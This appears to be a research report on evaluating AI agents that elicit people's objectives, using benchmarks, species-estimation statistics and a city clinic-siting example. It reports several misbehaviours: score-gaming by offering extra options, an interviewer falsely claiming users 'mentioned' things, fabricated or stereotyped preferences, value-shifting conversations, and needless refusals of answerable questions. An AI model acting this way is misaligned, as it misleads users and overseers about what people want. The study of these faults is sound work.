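Researchers can avoid the problem of not knowing a user's full list of preferences by writing the list themselves. They give it to a language model that plays the user and reveals each preference only when the agent asks about it. The researchers can then calculate recall exactly.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this method for travel planning. Its simulated travellers only hint at what they want. For instance, one who wants a direct flight might say that she keeps her schedule tight. The study tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best brought out 26% of the preferences by asking, and the simulated traveller volunteered another 8% when the conversation stalled.

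In a second version of the test, models could recommend several options for each booking, and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, the highest of any model, even though the share of preferences revealed in its conversations fell from 27% to 15%. It evidently scored higher by offering more options rather than by learning more about the traveller, just as a 200-item list achieves perfect recall.

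A newer benchmark, *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports both recall and precision. It gave AI agents 130 vague phone tasks, such as booking the user's "usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The agents could find the restaurant in a log of 3,051 things the user had done, but had to ask about the time and the number of guests. Recall was the share of the details missing from the log that the agent asked about. Precision was the share of its questions that obtained one of these details for the first time, so asking about the restaurant lowered precision.

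Seven agents had recall between 11% and 44% and precision between 60% and 77%. The researchers then told two of them to clear up anything uncertain before starting.

| | Recall | Precision | Questions per task | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking when it chose to | 26% | 60% | 0.24 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to clarify first | 85% | 43% | 1.37 | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking when it chose to | 21% | 71% | 0.21 | 26% |
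| Qwen3.8-27B, told to clarify first | 69% | 61% | 0.84 | 35% |

This instruction more than tripled recall, so the low scores were partly due to the agents' tendency not to ask. But with it, more than half of Claude Sonnet 5's questions were unnecessary. The extra questions may still be worthwhile when choosing a clinic site, because each takes a few seconds and the building will last for decades.

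All these simulated users know exactly what they want. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real users by removing some of the details from detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. Seven models asked a question in fewer than 11% of cases. Training one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask raised its average $F_1$ on the vaguest requests from 0.38 to 0.67. But the untrained model scored only 0.58 on the complete requests, so failing to ask isn't the only cause of low scores on this benchmark.

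More importantly, users had typed the details that Zhang and colleagues removed. Recovering those details shows that an agent can elicit what people can already say, but not that it can help them remember what they have forgotten.

*AcCoRD* (2026) comes a little closer with a benchmark in which some preferences form during the conversation. For example, a simulated shopper may want carbon-fibre plates in her running shoes only after the agent mentions a shoe that has them. The strongest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied about 80% of the firm preferences that shoppers held from the start but had not mentioned, and only 23% of those that an option had to trigger. In travel planning, it satisfied 88% and 65% respectively. But each booking had only about 14 options, one of which satisfied every preference, so an agent could choose correctly without learning the triggered preference.

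Such preferences make recall harder to define. Suppose the clinic agent mentions a play area and a resident decides she wants one. The agent may have reminded her of something she already wanted or given her a new objective. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them, and tests this on simulated shoppers whose preferences grow as the agent explains things. On this view, a new objective can be a success. But researchers should count new objectives separately, because otherwise an agent could raise its recall by talking people into them.

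A fixed list of preferences leaves out other features of real people. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated users don't vary in how they volunteer or revise preferences, and that there may be no single correct answer when real preferences conflict or depend on context.

Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 AI simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative and gave out information too early, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. The human participants were following written instructions, so even they didn't have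 to work out what they wanted.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user, about the same as the gap between the two best agents in *iPrefBench*. Benchmarks like these are good for finding large faults, such as never asking anything, but a lead of a few points may not carry over to real people.

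Researchers also often use an AI to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing. If it accepts matches that are too loose, every score rises. Suppose one of the clinic agent's four unmatched objectives is "maximise ease of visiting" and the AI counts it as a match for step-free access. Recall rises from 75% to 88%, weighted recall from 65% to 85% and precision from 60% to 70%, but the planners may still choose a building with steps.

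Ning and colleagues checked their AI judge against people on 100 sampled runs. The judge agreed with people on about 95% of the judgements used to calculate recall and 94% of those used for precision. This is reassuring, but it's easier to tell whether an agent has asked about the number of guests than whether the objective "ease of visiting" covers steps. A study of objectives would therefore need its own check of the judge, by people who don't know which list came from the AI.

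### Whether the missing objective changes the decision

Every missing objective lowers recall, even if including it would not have changed the choice. The earlier comparison of clinic sites A and B shows how misleading this can be. Each row below omits one of the four objectives and shows the value lost, measured using all four.

| Missing objective | Recall | Weighted recall | Site chosen | Value lost |
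|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 75% | 65% | B | 0 |
| Cost | 75% | 75% | B | 0 |
| Staff retention | 75% | 75% | A | 0.065 |
| Noise | 75% | 85% | B | 0 |

Only the list without staff retention leads to the wrong site. The list without travel time has the lowest weighted recall but still leads to the right site, because travel time favours site A and site B wins even when travel time is counted.

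Measuring the value lost by omitting an objective requires knowing how much that objective matters and how each option performs on it. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) introduces a benchmark that makes this possible for simulated users of web agents. Each user has 27 attributes, and between 40% and 60% of the useful ones are hidden at the start. Researchers can calculate exactly how much each preference the agent didn't ask about would have been worth, and therefore whether a question was worth asking.

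With real people, someone has to find a missing objective before anyone can weight it. The nearest practical test is to work out which option is best using a person's first list, then again using the longest list she has endorsed. If the choice stays the same, the added objectives didn't matter for those options. They might still matter if a third site came up, or prompt someone to look for one.

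An agent can also make a good choice by luck. In *iPrefBench*, Kimi K3 asked for only 16% of the details it could not have known, but got right about 39% of the choices that depended on them, presumably in part by guessing. A city that looked only at the outcome would not know that such an agent might guess wrong next time.

### Estimating what nobody has mentioned

Ecologists counting species have a similar problem because they can't see the ones they missed. In *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Species Diversity, and Biotic Similarity*, Gotelli and Chao (2013) imagine two woodlands with 20 tree species each. In one, all the species are equally common, and two samples of 20 trees contain 15 and 13 species. In the other, one species makes up 81% of the trees, and the samples contain only three and four species. The number of species in a sample is therefore a poor guide to the total.

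The rarest species in the sample are more informative. If many species turn up only once, others probably exist that happened not to turn up at all. If nearly every species turns up several times, few are likely to be missing. The same reasoning applies to objectives, with people in place of samples. A formula known as Chao2 turns it into an estimate:

$$S = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{m-1}{m} \cdot \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

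Here $S$ is the estimated total number of objectives, $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number already mentioned, and $m$ is the number of people. $f_1$ is the number of objectives named by exactly one person, and $f_2$ is the number named by exactly two.

Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain where the formula comes from. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that any one person names objective $i$. The expected number of objectives that nobody names is $E(f_0) = \sum_i (1-\pi_i)^m$. Nobody can observe $f_0$, but a standard result called the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality links it to $f_1$ and $f_2$:

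$$E(f_0) \cdot \frac{E(f_2)}{m(m-1)/2} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{E(f_1)}{m}\right)^2$$

Rearranging this gives the second term of the formula. Because of the "greater than or equal to" sign, the formula estimates a minimum. This minimum is close to the true total only if the rarest objectives, mentioned and unmentioned, are about equally likely to come up.

The Seagate Software interviews provide the numbers needed for an example. The 12 executives produced 39 objectives, of which one person named three and two people named seven. The calculation is new to this report:

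$$S = 39 + \frac{11}{12} \cdot \frac{3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 39.6$$

The estimate implies that the hour-long interviews missed less than one objective, but it depends on how Keeney grouped the executives' statements into the 39 objectives. For example, only one executive mentioned good corporate citizenship, and the published table appears to credit that person with three separate points under it. Counting these points as separate objectives raises $S_{\text{obs}}$ to 41 and $f_1$ to 5, which increases the estimated number of missing objectives from 0.6 to 1.6.

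The formula also assumes that the people are a random sample and answer independently. Keeney's interviewees were senior executives, and he encouraged them to discuss their lists with others. At best, the estimate covers the objectives that executives like these would eventually list, and it leaves out any that only Seagate's customers would have added.

This limit matters especially for AI. A researcher could run the same prompt 12 times, treat each run as a person and apply the formula. If the last few runs produced nothing new, the estimate would suggest that the combined list was complete. But if the model never lists step-free access, then $\pi_i$ is zero for that objective and no number of runs will reveal it. The estimate would show only that more runs of the same prompt would probably add nothing. That's a good reason to stop running the prompt and ask someone else, such as a wheelchair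 user, or at least try a different model.

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. Someone who asks an AI for objectives usually sees only one answer, so researchers should report how much recall varies between runs and how low it falls in the worst run. Merging the runs can raise recall, but it also keeps every run's mistakes, so precision may fall.

### A test that would answer the question

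A convincing test would use people's real decisions instead of simulated ones. It could go like this:

1. Researchers recruit people who are about to make an important decision, such as choosing a job or a care home for a parent. Nobody has published these people's objectives, so the AI can't have memorised them.
2. Each person writes a list alone, before getting any help.
3. The researchers randomly assign each person one kind of help: a written warning with a target for additional objectives, an interview with a decision analyst, an interview with an AI agent, or a list drafted by an AI.
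4. Everyone then ticks items on a master list. The researchers compile it from participants' own lists, analysts, people who have already made the same kind of decision, and several AI models. They also mix in foils, which are plausible objectives that almost nobody in that situation would hold.
5. Judges who don't know what help each person received match the wordings.
6. A week later, participants divide 100 points among their objectives, in random order and with no sign of where each one came from. They also mark any that were new to them.
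7. The researchers record what each person chooses, and ask months later what they wish they had considered.

The warning and target belong in the comparison because they take almost no effort to add. If an AI interview recovers no more objectives than one extra sentence does, there is little reason to use the interview. The delay in step 6 gives people time to forget which objectives the AI suggested, so they are less likely to rate those objectives higher or lower because of their source.

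We can use the foils to estimate how many ticks are mistakes. Suppose people tick 10% of the foils, and one person ticks 14 of the 30 genuine items. If she also ticks 10% of the genuine items that aren't among her own objectives, about two of her 14 ticks are mistakes. The true number is probably higher, since genuine items are more tempting to tick than foils.

About 400 people would be enough for the study, with about 100 in each of four groups. Bond and colleagues' results imply that the number of objectives people missed had a standard deviation of about five. With that much variation, groups of this size would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting a difference of two missed objectives between two kinds of help.

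To show that an AI is reliable, and not just helpful on average, the researchers should define failure before they see the results. They might count a list as a failure if it lacks any of the five objectives the person later gives the most points, or if she holds fewer than 80% of the objectives on it. Even if the AI never failed, they would need to test it on 59 decisions to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time, because an AI with a 5% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 59 decisions without a failure. If the AI failed once, they would need 93 decisions.

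## Objectives nobody holds: how they arise and how to catch them

A list of everything a resident wants from the new clinic can still misrepresent her if it also includes things she doesn't want. An invented preference is an objective that an agent attributes to a person who did not hold it and would not endorse it on reflection. Giving it weight leaves less for the objectives she does hold, which can lead the city to choose the wrong site.

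Here are three illustrations of how one might arise at the clinic:

- A mother mentions her two small children. The agent adds "maximise parking" to her list, although she goes everywhere by bus.
- The agent suggests "minimise the building's carbon emissions" to a retired man. He agrees because it sounds right, but he wouldn't accept a longer journey or a higher bill for it.
- A woman who lives beside one of the sites cares most about patients' journeys. After ten minutes of talking with the agent about her street, she cares most about noise. The next morning she is back to journeys.

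The agent guessed wrong about the mother, the retired man agreed too easily, and the conversation changed the neighbour's priorities. Asking each of them whether the objective is theirs would probably expose the mistake about the mother, but the other two would say yes.

### Filling gaps with guesses

Language models often fail to detect when they lack the information to determine what someone wants. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of many items and asked questions that the ranking could not answer.

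Suppose a resident ranks a short journey first, step-free access second, evening opening third and parking fourth. One site offers the short journey and parking, and the other offers step-free access and evening opening. We can't tell from her ranking which site she prefers, because it doesn't show how much more she values one item than the next. It also doesn't show where she would place a café, which she never mentioned.

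The table shows how often the models missed gaps like these when the full list had 50 items.

| Model | Choosing between two bundles of items | Comparing two unranked items | Ranking four items, two of them unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 37% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When choosing between bundles, the models nearly always picked the one with the person's highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other held 20. At most 17% of their responses mentioned making an assumption. When the ranking did determine the answer, the models were almost always right, so confusion about the task doesn't explain these choices.

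The last column shows the behavior closest to inventing an objective. The models usually ranked all four items, so they made up positions for the two that the person had left out.

Giving the models "not enough information" as a possible answer had mixed results. When the preferences were presented as a long series of pairwise comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from recognising almost none of the gaps to recognising nearly all of them, but its accuracy on the hardest answerable questions fell from 100% to 33%. Letting the models write code did not help with the bundles or the rankings, because they wrote their assumption into the program.

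All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, GPT-6 Astra's usual mistake was to step in when it could simply have acted.

Models guess even more when they have only a few facts about someone. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift. A separate model then sorted every claim about the user into one of four categories. The examples in this table are illustrative and concern a resident who has told the agent that she is a nurse, works nights and has a dog.

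| Category | Meaning | Clinic example | Average share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | She works nights | 26% |
| Reasonable | Adds one step of common sense | Early appointments may suit her badly | 32% |
| Stereotype | Relies on what people like her are supposed to want | As a nurse, she puts patients before cost | 11% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in what she said | She wants a café | 31% |

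Stereotypes and fabrications together made up 35% to 49% of claims, depending on the model. This probably overstates the problem for an agent that drafts objectives, because some of the tasks required invention. In tasks like describing a stranger's apartment from three facts, 59% of claims were unsupported. In more concrete tasks, such as choosing the gift, 27% were unsupported, which is still a high error rate for a list that a city will act on.

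A wrong entry can also do lasting damage if the agent stores it. In a small pilot with two fictional users, Sun and colleagues found that the models that accumulated guesses fastest deleted at most 5% of them in later rounds, but the prompt had told the models to keep earlier entries. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reversing a preference in the user's stored profile reversed 94.8% of sycophantic answers, in which a model goes along with what the user seems to think. If the mother's profile contains "wants parking", later advice may well favour the site with more parking.

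### Guesses that lean one way

Guesses about a thousand residents would add up if they shared a bias, whereas random ones might partly cancel out. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a bias in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, collected by Bhatia and colleagues. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the results into four broad values: growth, security, achievement and connection with others. Three models then chose between the options.

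Connection lost most often with all three models, and growth beat it in every forum, though not always by a statistically reliable margin. An agent that favors growth over connection might guess that a nurse wants training opportunities and overlook her wish to keep her team together.

This result is a reason to check whether an agent's unsupported guesses about residents show the same pattern, but it falls short of proving a bias. The researchers had no record of which option the people themselves preferred, and in some dilemmas, such as whether to stay loyal to an unkind friend, it may be right to put another value ahead of connection. They also assigned only one value to each option and forced the models to choose.

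### Agreeing with things one never said

An agent can present its own guess as something the user has already said. Bose and colleagues show a conversation in which an AI interviewer, trained by trial and error, kept telling a user that she had "mentioned" things she had not, including a liking for spoken repetition. The user was another language model, which accepted these claims, so training never corrected the habit.

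Experiments on choice blindness suggest that real people often don't object. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other one.

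People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Even with unlimited time and two quite different faces, they noticed no more than 27%. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, as if someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair.

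Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI-written text. Fifty people each picked the better answer from 20 pairs. Four times, the next screen showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify their choice. They failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant chose a sensible account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the swapped answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, for being "specific and accurate".

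People who don't object to a swap have sometimes noticed it. About 40% of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick afterwards without having objected to any. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from people's pupils that some detect the swaps covertly, which also challenges the idea that people are blind to them. For a planner the result is much the same, because a resident who notices a false objective and lets it pass still appears to have approved it.

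Residents would probably catch more errors about their own clinic than these participants did. The participants had no stake in the answers and agreed with earlier raters only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The two experiments did not swap objectives, but they do show that a fluent justification is poor evidence that someone held a preference before being told they did.

### Conversations that shift priorities

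An agent can also accurately record priorities that the conversation has just changed. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas that other people had posted online, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. After each one, they rated from 1 to 6 how closely 19 short descriptions of a person's values matched their own.

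For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people think, without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the same considerations. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of having a conversation from the effect of reading AI text.

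The main measure was personal focus, the average rating of seven items about one's own interests, such as success and independence, minus the average rating of ten items about security, tradition and other people. The researchers calculated how much it rose between the first and second dilemmas, then subtracted the change in the comparison group.

| Model | Extra rise in personal focus | In standard deviations |
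|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

Most of the rise came from items about achievement and status. People's concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the remaining differences were between −0.06 and 0.08 points and could easily have been due to chance. The whole session typically took half an hour, so the shift faded within minutes.

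The cause of the shift is less clear. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time or thought might explain it. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' own leanings played a part, and the direction of the shift loosely fits the finding that models rank connection last. Participants reused words and ideas from their conversations in their advice, but the amount they reused didn't explain how far their values shifted. Their opinion of the AI didn't predict it either, so user satisfaction isn't evidence that an agent has left users' priorities unchanged.

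The study measured broad values, not objectives for a decision, but a small shift can matter if an agent takes down someone's weights at the wrong moment. Return to clinic sites A and B, with the scores used earlier, and suppose the neighbour begins with these weights:

| | Travel time | Cost | Retention | Noise | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.660 | 0.645 |
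| Just after it | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.635 | 0.650 |

Moving 0.05 of the weight from patients' journeys to noise switches the resident's support from site A to site B. She loses little, because the two sites scored nearly the same for her. But if the agent nudges a thousand residents in the same direction, the city will see a shift in public opinion that the agent caused.

### Whether there was a list to begin with

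So far, "invented" has meant that the agent's list departs from what the person already wanted. But many psychologists doubt that people have a ready-made list of what they want. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) argue that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them, which makes measuring preferences more like building something than uncovering it. In a well-known demonstration, people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they were looking up a stored preference, they should favor the same bet both times.

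This is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to represent people's objectives faithfully. A resident who has never thought about where a clinic should go may have no objectives for it until the agent asks. The agent would then have nothing to recall or distort, and the retired man's objective about carbon emissions would be as much his own as anything else he said.

The argument doesn't hold for every preference. A woman who uses a wheelchair wanted to avoid steps long before any agent asked her. Choice blindness also seems to weaken on subjects people have thought about. Wu reports that people noticed 9% of the swaps with unfamiliar text and 13% with faces, but between a third and a half in an earlier experiment on moral questions. Even on moral questions, people missed at least half, and the comparison is rough because the methods differed.

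Payne and colleagues reply that when people do construct preferences on the spot, some ways of constructing them are better than others. They propose a "building code" to guard against known faults, and say it should depend on whether the purpose is, for example, to design something or to predict behaviour. A city forecasting how many people will visit a clinic needs to know what they will want on an ordinary day. When the city is choosing what to build, their considered views matter more.

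The reply works only if "better" can mean something other than "closer to the list they had before". It could mean that the objectives last. The neighbour's concern about noise fails that test, since it was gone by morning. But a preference that began with a trick can pass it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites evidence that people like things more after choosing them, and Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted the wrong face as their choice went on to favour it in later choices.

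A stricter test is whether the result depends on how people are questioned. The city could interview some residents about patients first and others about neighbours first. If both groups end up with similar lists, the lists reflect the residents' views more than the agent's influence. The bets fail this test because the answer depends on which question is asked.

The city can also tell people where an objective came from and see if they keep it. Suppose the retired man learns that the agent suggested lower carbon emissions to everybody. If he then drops the objective, he never really held it. If he keeps it and would accept a slightly longer journey for it, the city has no good reason to leave it out, even though he hadn't thought of it before.

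None of these tests needs an earlier list, so the reply holds up, but more than one list might pass. A resident could end up with either of two lists, depending on where her interview began, and still endorse the one she got after learning how it arose. In that case neither list is the true one, so the agent can't claim to have discovered what she wanted all along. It can still avoid inventing objectives in the sense that matters, by adding none she would disown.

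### Six safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | Main cost | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The person lists first | A few minutes before the agent is any help | Anything the agent adds later |
| Every objective carries its source | An extra check, and more to read | Genuine quotations that the agent misread |
| Foils mixed in | A longer list and a mild deception | Suggestions tailored to the person |
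| Rejecting is as easy as accepting | An answer for every item, and some real objectives lost | Suggestions people like the sound of |
| The person says why it matters | A sentence or two for each objective | Reasons made up on the spot |
| Ratings repeated days later | Delay, and people who never reply | False preferences that have taken hold |

Having people list their own objectives first is the check with the best evidence, mainly because seeing examples early made the business students' own lists less complete. Rahman and colleagues also suggest measuring people's priorities before the conversation starts. A first list shows which objectives appear only later, so the other checks can be focused on those, but it doesn't prevent invented preferences.

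The agent can attach a source to each objective by quoting the words that led to it. An ordinary program can then search the transcript for the quotation, which would have caught every false "You mentioned". A different model should judge whether the words support the objective. In Sun and colleagues' study, the judging model and a human agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim for 95% of 400 claims. The models' checks on themselves were less useful for deciding which model to trust. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its own claims as unsupported when the judge found 49%, and across the 12 models, those that flagged the fewest tended to make the most unsupported claims. With so few models, that pattern could be due to chance. A model's self-check was moderately good at picking out its own worst claims, so it may still be useful as a first filter.

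A genuine quotation can still mislead, as the resident's question about a ramp did, so people need to see the quotations too.

Little direct evidence supports the use of foils, or decoy objectives. The closest is the 2008 mentoring item, which students rated low but had no chance to tick. Foils are also a poor test of one person. A resident who ticks none of five foils might still tick up to 45% of such items in general, because someone who ticks at that rate would avoid all five about one time in 20. Foils work better as a test of the agent. A hundred residents with five foils each give 500 chances to tick, which is enough to show whether a new version of the agent leads people to accept more objectives they don't hold.

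Generic foils may also be easier to reject than an agent's real suggestions, which the agent tailors to the person. The city could instead use suggestions that the agent wrote for residents in quite different circumstances. For example, it could show people without a car a parking objective written for someone who drives everywhere. It should tell everyone beforehand that the list contains some foils, which removes most of the deception and may make people read more carefully.

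The evidence for making rejection easy is indirect. People in *Just-In-Time Objectives* almost always took a suggestion instead of writing their own objective, but the study didn't test an easier way to say no. A sensible design would have no boxes ticked in advance and three equal buttons, for "mine", "not mine" and "not sure". Any objective left unanswered would stay off the list. However, tired residents might press "not mine" for objectives they do hold, just to finish sooner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began refusing questions it could answer once it had an easy way to decline. Rewording objectives from residents' own first lists and counting how often they reject them would show whether this is happening.

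Asking why an objective matters is the weakest of the six as a test of whether someone holds it, since people in the choice blindness experiments gave good reasons for choosing faces they had rejected. The question still helps tell means from ends, but asking what the person would give up for the objective is probably a better test of whether it is real. The retired man can easily explain why carbon emissions matter, but he may hesitate when the agent asks whether he would travel five minutes longer to reduce them. Wu recommends having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice, which at least prevents them from fitting the criteria to the choice afterwards. The choice blindness experiments did not try either approach.

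Repeating the ratings works well against the kind of shift Rahman and colleagues found. That shift faded before the session ended, so a gap of a day would probably be long enough. The effects of deliberate persuasion last longer. They cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a bot told to change people's moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. An agent that argues for its suggestions could create preferences that survive a second rating, so residents should do that rating without the agent present. Some residents won't reply, and those who do may care more than the rest, so the city shouldn't treat silence as a withdrawal.

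A city consulting a thousand people can't afford every check on every objective, but it can save the expensive ones for objectives that might change the choice. The city should remove all the doubtful objectives together, see whether the choice changes, and go back to the residents if it does. It should test them together because objectives that wouldn't change the choice individually can do so in combination. In the original comparison, site B beat site A by 0.065. Suppose the agent has added "maximise space for a café" and "maximise parking", each with a weight of 0.10 before rescaling, and site A leads by 0.4 on both. Either objective alone would give A an extra 0.04, which is too little to change the choice, but together they give it 0.08, and A wins.
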